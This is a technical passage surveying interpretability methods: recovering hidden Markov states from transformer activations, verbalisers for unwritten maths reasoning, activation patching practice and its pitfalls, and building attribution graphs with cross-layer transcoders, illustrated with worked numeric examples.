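Nobody knows the true states behind ordinary text, so a state abstraction can't be checked against them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids this problem by using sequences generated from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol from each one. The experimenter knows every state and probability in the model.

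X used a process with four hidden states and six symbols. From the first state, for instance, the process stayed there 70 per cent of the time, moved to the second state 20 per cent of the time and moved to the third 10 per cent of the time. Three versions of the task shared these transition rules but varied how much the symbols revealed about the state. The first state emitted its most typical symbol 78 per cent of the time in the easy version, 45 per cent in the medium one and 24 per cent in the hard one. X trained five small two-layer transformers on each version until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor's.

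X then grouped activations into four clusters and used the known states in a calibration set to match each cluster to a hidden state. With the clusters and matches fixed, he labelled the activations from new sequences, estimated a transition table, and measured its distance from the true one by the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the rows:

$$\frac14 \sum_{i}\sum_{j} T_{ij} \ln \frac{T_{ij}}{\hat T_{ij}}.$$

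A perfect table scores zero. For comparison, X repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, with random labels, and on untrained transformers of the same design.

X used two interventions to test whether the states affected the output. In the swap test, he replaced an activation with one from another sequence and compared the effect when both activations were in the same recovered state with the effect when they were in different states. In state forcing, he replaced the activation at position 12 with the centre of one state's cluster, then measured how far the model's prediction was from that state's true symbol probabilities.

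| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained model | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained model | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Transition error, random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Reduction in loss from knowing the current state (nats) | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| Extra effect on output of a different-state swap (KL) | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
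| Distance from target, no forcing (KL) | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Distance from target, correct state forced | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Distance from target, wrong state forced | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy version, the recovered table was much closer to the truth than the shuffled one, but the table from the untrained model was almost as close. This is probably because the symbols nearly identify the state, and even random weights map different symbols to different vectors. The medium version gives the best evidence of learned structure. The trained model beat the untrained one with all five random seeds, and forcing a state moved the prediction towards that state's symbols. In the hard version, the table was no better than random, and forcing the wrong state worked about as well as forcing the right one.

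The order test followed the same pattern. Knowing the previous state as well as the current one reduced the loss by a further 0.011 nats in the easy version and 0.005 in the medium one, but slightly increased it in the hard one. The true process has no such memory, so the previous label probably helps because each label is an unreliable reading of the hidden state. Even in the easy version, the clusters identified the hidden state only 49 per cent of the time, though the best possible guess from the earlier symbols would have been right only 56 per cent.

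The hard version also shows that a process can have discrete states without the model's activations falling into matching groups. An ideal predictor keeps a belief, which gives each state a probability, such as 60 per cent for the first and 40 per cent for the second. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) reports that a linear readout can recover these beliefs, sometimes from the final residual stream and sometimes only from several layers together. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this work to large language models with such a process in their prompt. X could also read beliefs from his models, but his untrained transformers gave similar results, so the readings did not show that training had created the beliefs.

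The transition tables were no better with a sparse autoencoder, and were worse in the medium and hard versions. A second set of transition rules gave the same overall pattern. *Markovian Circuit Tracing for Transformer State Dynamic* (2026), an earlier version of X's work, reported stronger state-forcing results, but he has since replaced its design and headline figures. In the revised study, X still gave the clustering the true number of states and used known labels to name them. Someone investigating a real conversation would have neither the number nor the labels. X does not claim that large language models work as state machines.

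### Competition mathematics without written working

The octagon question came from *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, which tests whether verbalisers can reveal the intermediate steps of a calculation. The researchers used natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 600 problems from US middle-school competitions and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, repeated the new problem five times, and required an immediate answer. The verbaliser then described the model's state at the last position before the answer, without seeing the problem.

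Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description five times on whether it predicted the model's output and whether it showed a method, intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning, or a mistake that would explain a wrong answer. The researchers took the median grade. The five grades agreed closely on the output but much less on intermediate values and mistakes.

Gemma answered only 15 per cent of all the problems correctly and Llama 18 per cent, so the main results cover the 123 easiest problems. Each model got 45 of these right. The table gives the share of descriptions that met each standard:

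| Description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Gives a reasonably coherent chain | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The Qwen2.5 descriptions were much worse. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers over the full set, and only two descriptions identified a mistake that explained the specific answer with reasonable confidence.

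These rates depend on the model as well as the verbaliser, because the model may not have computed the missing steps. Linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80 per cent of the time at the last layer. At the verbaliser's layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, they did no better than always guessing "1". Belay's models may not have computed the expected intermediate value either, since his probes couldn't find it although the models answered correctly.

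The controls also cast doubt on the successful descriptions. The researchers varied the price in a problem about cans of soup, which changed the answer. For all three models, the average activation across the variants was closer to the true activation than the reconstruction from the description was. In another control, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up descriptions from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor recovered the activation as well from the best of ten made-up descriptions as from the real one. A plausible chain could therefore be the verbaliser's own guess at how to solve the problem.

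Gemma answered 561 instead of 6 when asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and added the resulting change to Gemma's state, the answer became 6. This is weak evidence that the mistake caused the wrong answer, because simply disturbing the state was often enough to correct an answer. Across 65 promising problems, a problem's own edit corrected the answer 11 times, and an edit from a randomly chosen other problem did so 10 times.

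An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B produced more fluent reasoning. Given activations from the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, apparently just as often when Qwen3 8B had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was probably reconstructing the problem and solving it.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B with problems from the MATH benchmark. Some of their verbalisers received states from 28 layers, and some also received a summary of earlier positions. On average across all versions, the share of descriptions that mentioned a plausible technique rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Their judge accepted any technique that suited the problem and the answer, so a good guess could also pass. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev. Explanations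 from his decoder identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. This suggests that a description can be specific enough to identify a state without explaining it well.

### States created by the clustering

K-means returns the requested number of clusters even if the activations form one continuous group. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) divided the written reasoning of three language models into steps, sorted the steps into five clusters, and named the clusters by hand. They concluded that the transitions between clusters reflect meaningful phases, such as describing a scenario, evaluating options and giving an answer.

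The method itself could produce much of that order. Yu and colleagues represented each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix that sums information from all the steps so far. Adding a step can never lower these eigenvalues, so they grow as the reply gets longer, whatever it is about. Clustering steps by these eigenvalues will therefore tend to separate early steps from late ones. The cluster names are also doubtful, because in Llama's answers to questions about social situations, the "Scenario Description" cluster came fourth out of five on average, after "Answer Synthesis".

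An investigator can test for this by changing the number of clusters and the random seed, shuffling the order of the steps, and repeating the analysis on an untrained model. Yu and colleagues did not shuffle the steps or analyze an untrained model, and X's easy version shows why the comparison with an untrained model matters.

### Surprising words

A sudden change in the activations may reflect the next word more than any change of plan. Malone (2026), in *observer*, fitted a simple linear model to the most recent hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B and used it to predict the next one. Malone initially interpreted large prediction errors as signs that Qwen's output was becoming unstable, which software could then correct. The second version of the paper rejected this interpretation because the errors peaked at the starts of words, at punctuation and between items in a list, all of which are normal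 in good prose.

One correction appeared to help after it changed a single token, from a space to "Use", and the model wrote a recipe with quantities instead of a bare list of steps. The later states differed because the text had changed, and nothing suggested that the correction had made them more stable. In another test, the error fell after Malone moved both the measurement and the correction one layer earlier, but the error was naturally lower at that layer, and the correction had been applied only once in five runs.

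To support a claim that the model changed its plan, an investigator should compare the suspected moment with equally surprising words and similar punctuation elsewhere in the text, using the same layer throughout.

### Sequence and cause

An earlier state may have caused a later one, or both may have come from the prompt. Gemma could calculate $n(n-3)/2$ for $n = 8$ when given the formula, but this is weak evidence that it did so in the octagon problem.

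States at earlier positions can be just as misleading. In the mathematics test, preventing the last token from using most of the processing at the positions between the problem and the answer had a fairly small effect. Reasoning that a verbaliser finds at those positions may therefore have contributed little to the answer.

A transition table can't show whether one state causes the next, even if it predicts well. X's interventions support a link between a state and the symbol predicted at the same position, but they did not test causation between successive states.

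Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran the model again, which showed directly whether the mark had changed the answer. A judge then had to decide from the verbaliser's description of the model's state at the mark whether the mark had influenced the answer. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the verbaliser raised it. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

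## Testing which states caused the output

Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading mark from the prompt and ran the model again to test whether the mark had changed the answer. Activation patching applies the same kind of test to an internal state.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose a model completed "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and an investigator wants to know why it didn't write "Paris". The test takes four steps:

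1. Choose a contrast prompt that differs only in the respect under study, such as "The Louvre is in the city of". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run both prompts and save the activations. Researchers call the run they want to explain the clean run and the other the corrupted run, although there is nothing wrong with its text.
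3. Run the contrast prompt again, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the clean run. This could be the layer-20 state at the last token of the landmark's name. All later layers then work from the new value.
4. Subtract the logit of "Paris" from the logit of "Rome" in each of the three runs, and compare the results.

Writing LD for this logit difference, the normalised effect of the patch is

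$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 3 (invented numbers), the effect is $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the full difference. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

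The effects of different states need not add up to 1, so an effect of 0.8 doesn't mean that the state contributed 80 per cent of the total. The layer-21 state at the same position might also score 0.8, because it carries the same information forward. The ratio is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs have similar logit differences, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference doesn't show which token's logit changed. In the example, it would rise from −1 to 3 whether the patch raised the logit for "Rome" by 4 or lowered the logit for "Paris" by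 4. A patch that simply damages the model can lower the logit for "Paris", since the corrupted run strongly favours that token. Checking the two logits separately shows which one changed.

### From noise to matched prompts

Meng and colleagues introduced the noise-based version of this test in 2022, building on work by Vig and colleagues, who had applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This statistical method measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to its original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back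 only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied three parts of the procedure and found that each affected the result.

With noise, the effect of the MLPs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. Replacing the noise with a similar subject, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum", made the peak two to five times lower and hard to make out.

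Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as these sums, so the layers' effects were not simply additive. A result from a group of layers therefore applies to the group as a whole rather than to its middle layer.

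The third change replaced probability with the logit difference. With swapped subjects, the subject's last token looked 4.33 times as important as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as important when measured by the logit difference.

Measuring probability can also miss components that make the correct answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda show this with a standard test in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Two attention heads are known to lower the score of the correct name. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the two heads when they measured probability, but both when they measured the logit difference.

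The evidence that a narrow band of layers recalls facts depends partly on how the researchers ran the test, though Zhang and Nanda don't call the earlier results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts and measuring the logit difference wherever possible.

### What each kind of intervention can answer

| Intervention | Question | Main limitation |
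|---|---|---|
| Restore: put a clean state into the corrupted run | Is this state enough to bring back the answer? | Misses components that only work together |
| Remove: put a corrupted state into the clean run | Does the answer depend on this state? | Misses components that have a substitute |
| Replace with zeros | Does the answer need anything from this component? | The component may never output zeros in normal use |
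| Replace with a dataset average | Does the answer need what is specific to this prompt? | The average may not resemble any real state |
| Patch one position or component | Where is the effect located? | Misses joint effects |
| Patch many together | Does this group matter? | Doesn't show which members matter |
| Estimate the effect from gradients | Which components are worth patching? | Can be badly wrong for large changes |

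Suppose an attention head adds one vector that promotes city names and another that promotes Rome. Replacing the head's output with zeros removes both. Replacing it with an average over many prompts about cities roughly preserves the city vector and removes the Rome vector. Replacing it with the output from the Louvre prompt also preserves the city vector, but swaps the Rome vector for one that promotes Paris. If only the zeros make the answer wrong, the head matters for naming a city but not for choosing Rome over Paris. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, offers zeros for cases with no contrast pair and warns that they take the model outside its normal range.

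Patching many positions at once quickly shows whether an effect exists, and patching single positions can then locate it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted input, uses both methods. At each layer, it replaces the activations at all the corrupted positions together, then does the same for the clean positions. It then patches positions individually and finds that a small subset carries most of the repair signal.

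The components a search finds also depend on which words differ in the contrast prompt. In the sentence about John and Mary, three heads copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching generally found at most one of the three. When they changed the names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

Full runs become expensive when there are many components to test. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so patching every head once takes 1,024 runs for a single pair of prompts, and far more if each position gets its own patch. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to every activation. For an activation $a$ in the corrupted run, the estimate is

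$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the two values. Suppose that $m$ equals $a$ up to 1 and then stays at 1, and that the patch would lower $a$ from 3 to 0. The true change is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first two-thirds of the way and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, which is correct. The variant takes more computation because it needs a gradient at each point. In practice it uses only a few points, so its result is approximate, and important components still need a real patch.

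### Redundant components

Suppose that heads A and B each copy "Rome" to the last position, and that either is enough to produce the answer. If a researcher removes A, B still supplies the answer, and if the researcher removes B, A does. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore find both irrelevant, although the answer disappears when both are gone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this case with an OR gate, and contrast it with an AND gate, where the answer needs both components:

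| Test | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | Answer stays | Answer lost |
| Remove both | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Restore one | Answer returns | No change |
| Restore both | Answer returns | Answer returns |

Running the search in both directions finds both kinds of component in this simple case. Real circuits mix the two, so some components only show an effect in joint tests. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Researchers therefore need a reason to suspect particular components, such as two heads attending to the same token and adding similar vectors to the residual stream. They can also remove a suspected group all together. If the model still gives the same answer, something outside the group can produce it.

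### Components that compensate

Some substitute components become active only after the original ones are switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name when a researcher switches off the heads that normally do it. They also cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of a removed component's effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

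To measure the head's direct contribution, a researcher can remove it while holding all later components at their values from the original run, so that they cannot compensate. The head contributed 2.0 in the recorded run, but removing it while letting later components adjust would have lowered the difference by only 0.6. Both figures are correct. The first helps explain how the model produced the answer, and the second predicts what would happen if an engineer disabled the head.

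Holding components fixed can also show which route an effect takes. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token while keeping the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which indicates that these states influence the answer through later MLPs. Path patching is more selective because it changes only what one component passes to another. It can show whether one head affects the output through a second head, or affects it directly while the second head only amplifies or weakens the first head's signal.

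Some heads work against the answer, so removing them raises the score. A proposed circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of these harmful ones can therefore appear to reproduce the model's full performance.

### States that never occur in normal runs

A patch can also change the output by putting the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this with random noise. In 500 clean runs on the sentences about two people, the name-copying heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that normally direct this attention. The normalised effect was 1.04, a full recovery, when the names had been swapped, but only 0.49 when noise had been added. The noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing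 the information. It also made one early head look harmful, although that head normally helps the model find the right name.

Matched prompts reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Putting one state from the Colosseum prompt into a run on the Louvre prompt mixes information about two landmarks, and later layers can still use "Louvre" from other positions. Patches from unrelated prompts, adjusted to change the activation by the same amount, show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the activation alone. This comparison undermined the mathematics result with Gemma, where edits from other problems corrected almost as many answers as the matching edits.

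### Sufficient neurons

Removing a state tests whether it was necessary for the output, and restoring it tests whether it was sufficient. Both results hold only relative to the chosen contrast. In the OR case, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for sufficient conditions. Each condition is a set of neurons with a fixed value for each, and it counts as sufficient if fixing those values keeps the model's next token the same in at least 90 per cent of altered versions of the prompt.

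WASD first creates altered prompts by deleting or replacing words. It then uses Circuit Tracer, a tool for building attribution graphs, to record each neuron's activation and its contribution to the output. Starting with the largest contributor, it adds a neuron to a set only if that makes the output more stable, and it stops when stability reaches 90 per cent. Finally, it removes any neuron the set doesn't need. The search is greedy, so it may miss a smaller set.

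On Gemma-2-2B, WASD needed to fix an average of 1.53 neurons for sentiment classification and 2.82 for completing factual statements. The output stayed the same in about 92 per cent of sentiment cases and 93 per cent of factual ones. Fixing the ten largest contributors from Circuit Tracer preserved the output in only 31 and 50 per cent, respectively. The comparison doesn't include how often the output would have stayed the same with no neurons fixed, so it doesn't show how much of WASD's stability comes from fixing them.

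The larger problem is that WASD fixes each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation recorded across the altered prompts, a multiplier chosen because it worked well in a search. These values are far from the neuron's activation in the original run. The results therefore show that a few neurons can force an output when set to extreme values, but not that their ordinary activity produced it.

Yu and colleagues also used WASD to find neurons for Chinese output from a few Chinese prompts. Fixing these neurons made Gemma continue English prompts in Chinese 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for ordinary prompting. This is strong control, but the English prompts gave the model no reason to switch languages. To explain a recorded output, an investigator would have to fix the neurons at their original values and check whether the output stays the same when other things change.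 A separate test would be to remove the neurons from the original run and check whether the output depended on them.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, point out that a successful intervention doesn't prove that a behaviour is located where the researcher intervened, since changes elsewhere may work just as well. They trained interventions to switch a model between two answers, such as "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in". One method added a learned vector to each activation. The vectors pointed in different directions each time they repeated the training, so a vector's success doesn't show that its direction is the one the model itself uses. The other method only strengthened, weakened or reversed existing activations, and in tests on GPT-2 small it switched the answers about as well. It also has far fewer numbers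 to learn. For a 19-token prompt on the larger GPT-2 XL, scaling one activation per layer and position takes 912, while adding a vector at each of those places takes about 1.46 million. Training for the scaling method penalised changes to unrelated tokens and rewarded leaving most activations alone, which makes the result easier to interpret but not unique.

### Two shortcuts

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, propose finding the important components without interventions or gradients. Their fingerprints have nothing to do with checking a replay. They run the two answers, say "Rome" and "Paris", through the model by themselves and subtract one final-layer state from the other. This gives a direction $\Delta r$ that separates the answers. They then run the clean and corrupted prompts and record how much each component's output differs between them, $\Delta o_c$. The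 component's direct score is

$$S_c = \left\langle \Delta o_c,\; \frac{W_c^{\top}\Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert} \right\rangle,$$

where $W_c$ is the matrix that maps the component's output into the residual stream. For example, if $W_c$ changes nothing, the answer direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a head's output differs by $(2, 1)$, the score is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$. Further steps give a component credit for influencing later ones.

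They tested the method on four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how far the selected circuits' performance was from the full model's. On the sentences about two people, the distance was 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.00 to 0.03 for a strong method based on integrated gradients. On multiple-choice questions, it was 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.04 to 0.05.

Agreement with actual patching depended on the metric. Pushing the selected heads along the answer directions lowered the probability of the right name to 0.014, while patching lowered it to 0. The logit differences were further apart, at −4.07 for pushing and −7.34 for patching. The method also ignores layer normalisation and covers only the last token position, which is a serious gap for a question like the Colosseum one, where much of the relevant computation may happen at the landmark's name. The scores are best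 used to choose which components to patch.

The other shortcut is to train a model to predict the results of patching. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this on factual prompts. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B correctly predicted both whether patching the original Qwen3-8B would change its answer and what the new answer would be 64.0 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task, was correct 54.1 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-8B without this training was correct 5.0 per cent of the time. The gap between the two trained models supports the idea that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

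Even so, more than a third of the predictions were wrong. The patches were also coarse, because the researchers divided the layers into four blocks, averaged the activations within each block, and inserted the average at every layer of that block. A correct prediction therefore can't identify a specific layer. The researchers recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. On a short prompt, running one patch takes about as much computation as asking for the prediction, so anyone with access to the activations has little reason to rely on the prediction alone.

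### What to report

"The state at the landmark's name caused the answer" is too vague for another researcher to check. At a minimum, a causal claim should include the following:

- The contrast, with both prompts in full.
- The metric, including the two tokens compared and how much each one's logit moved.
- The replacement: which component, layer and position the researcher changed, where the new value came from, and whether later components were free to respond. This also shows whether the test was for sufficiency or necessity.
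- The effect size, with the three original values as well as the ratio. Scores of 4, −1 and 3 give the same 0.8 as 0.04, −0.01 and 0.03, but the second set could be mostly rounding error. If there were several prompt pairs, the report should give the spread as well as the average.
- The controls. These should include the same patch at other positions, equally large patches from unrelated prompts, and the joint removal of likely substitutes before the researcher calls any component irrelevant.

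## Building an attribution graph for one output

Activation patching tests states that an investigator already suspects are important, and the result depends on the contrast prompt. An attribution graph is built from the recorded prompt alone and suggests which features mattered and how they affected each other. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the features active in the run and the output token, and its edges give the linear effect of each node on later ones. Anthropic published the standard procedure in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time.

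### Replacing the MLPs with features

The main obstacle to building the graph is the nonlinear function inside each MLP. Sparse autoencoders can split the states before and after an MLP into features, but an earlier feature still affects a later one through the MLP, so its effect depends on everything else in the state. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP and predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features.

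Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ compares the residual stream $x^\ell$ with each feature's direction. JumpReLU leaves a result unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, which gives the activations $a^\ell$. The decoders then rebuild the MLP output as $\hat y^\ell$, using features from this layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises

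$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ combines all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. As in a sparse autoencoder, the two terms penalise reconstruction error and active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one, so the penalty mostly limits how many features are active. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

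Cross-layer transcoder features write to many layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. A model often strengthens the same concept in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features at layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The drawback is that the shorter path may leave out steps the model actually performed.

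The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token.

### Making the copy exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with transcoder features and call the result a replacement model. Errors at one layer affect the next, so the replacement model drifts away from the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

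To explain a recorded output, researchers build a closer copy for that prompt, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights, the denominators used in layer normalisation, and its MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and hold the attention weights and denominators at their saved values.
3. At each layer and position, add the part of the MLP output that the features failed to reproduce, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, as a constant.

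On this prompt, the local copy has exactly the same activations and logits as the original, regardless of how good the features are. If every feature were inactive, the constant error terms would equal the MLP outputs and the copy would still match. The graph is useful only if most of the influence on the output passes through features instead of error terms.

### From features to edges

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the thresholds of the features are the only nonlinear steps left. The effect of one node on the input to another is therefore a simple product,

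$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two nodes. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector by its saved attention weight and by a fixed matrix.

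The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, and their activation counts as 1. For any feature, the input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t} = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

plus a constant if the encoder has a bias. The software finds all the edges into one node with a single backward pass from that node. Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and can work backwards through the most influential nodes first, which saves computation on long prompts.

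### A graph with five nodes

Suppose a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas, and the graph contains the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, a "city" feature, one error node and the "Austin" logit.

| Source | Target | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" token | "Texas" feature | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Error node | "Texas" feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Dallas" token | "city" feature | 1 | 2 | 2 |
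| "Texas" feature | "Austin" logit | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| "city" feature | "Austin" logit | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "Dallas" token | "Austin" logit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error node | "Austin" logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "Texas" feature receives $3 + 1 = 4$. This exceeds its threshold of 1.5, so its activation is 4. In this example, its decoders add $(0.6, 0.8)$ per unit of activation at the position of "Dallas". An attention head copies half of this, $(0.3, 0.4)$, to the last position, where the direction for "Austin" is $(3, 1.5)$. The feature's virtual weight to the logit is therefore $0.3 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.5$, and multiplying by its activation gives an edge of $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The logit's total input is $6 - 1 + 2 + 1 = 8$.

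Most of the influence of "Dallas" is indirect. To measure it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. The inputs to "Texas" become 0.75 from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the error node. The inputs to "Austin" become 0.6 from "Texas", 0.2 from "Dallas", and 0.1 each from "city" and the error node. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these normalised edges, the calculation for every pair of nodes is

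$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The influence of "Dallas" is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.75$, of which only 0.2 is direct. The error node's influence is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. So three quarters of the influence on the output starts at a token in the prompt, a share that Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. The rest starts at the error node, which nobody can interpret.

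Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a chosen share of the total. Here the scores are 0.75 for "Dallas", 0.6 for "Texas", 0.25 for the error node and 0.1 for "city", which add up to 1.7. With a limit of 80 per cent, only "Dallas" and "Texas" remain alongside the logit, as together they account for 79 per cent. The pruned graph has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and another through "Texas". It looks tidier than the full graph partly because it omits the error node, which supplied a quarter of the input to "Texas". Counting everything pruned as an error lowers the replacement score from 0.75 to 0.65.

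The influence scores also ignore signs. "City" counts as a positive 0.1 even though it lowers the "Austin" logit. The edges don't directly predict what would happen if a node were missing, either. Crediting "Dallas" with its direct edge, three quarters of the edge from "Texas", and the whole edge from "city" gives $2 + 4.5 - 1 = 5.5$. But without "Dallas", the input to "Texas" would be 1, below its threshold, so the feature would switch off. The logit would fall from 8 to 1, a drop of 7.

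### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

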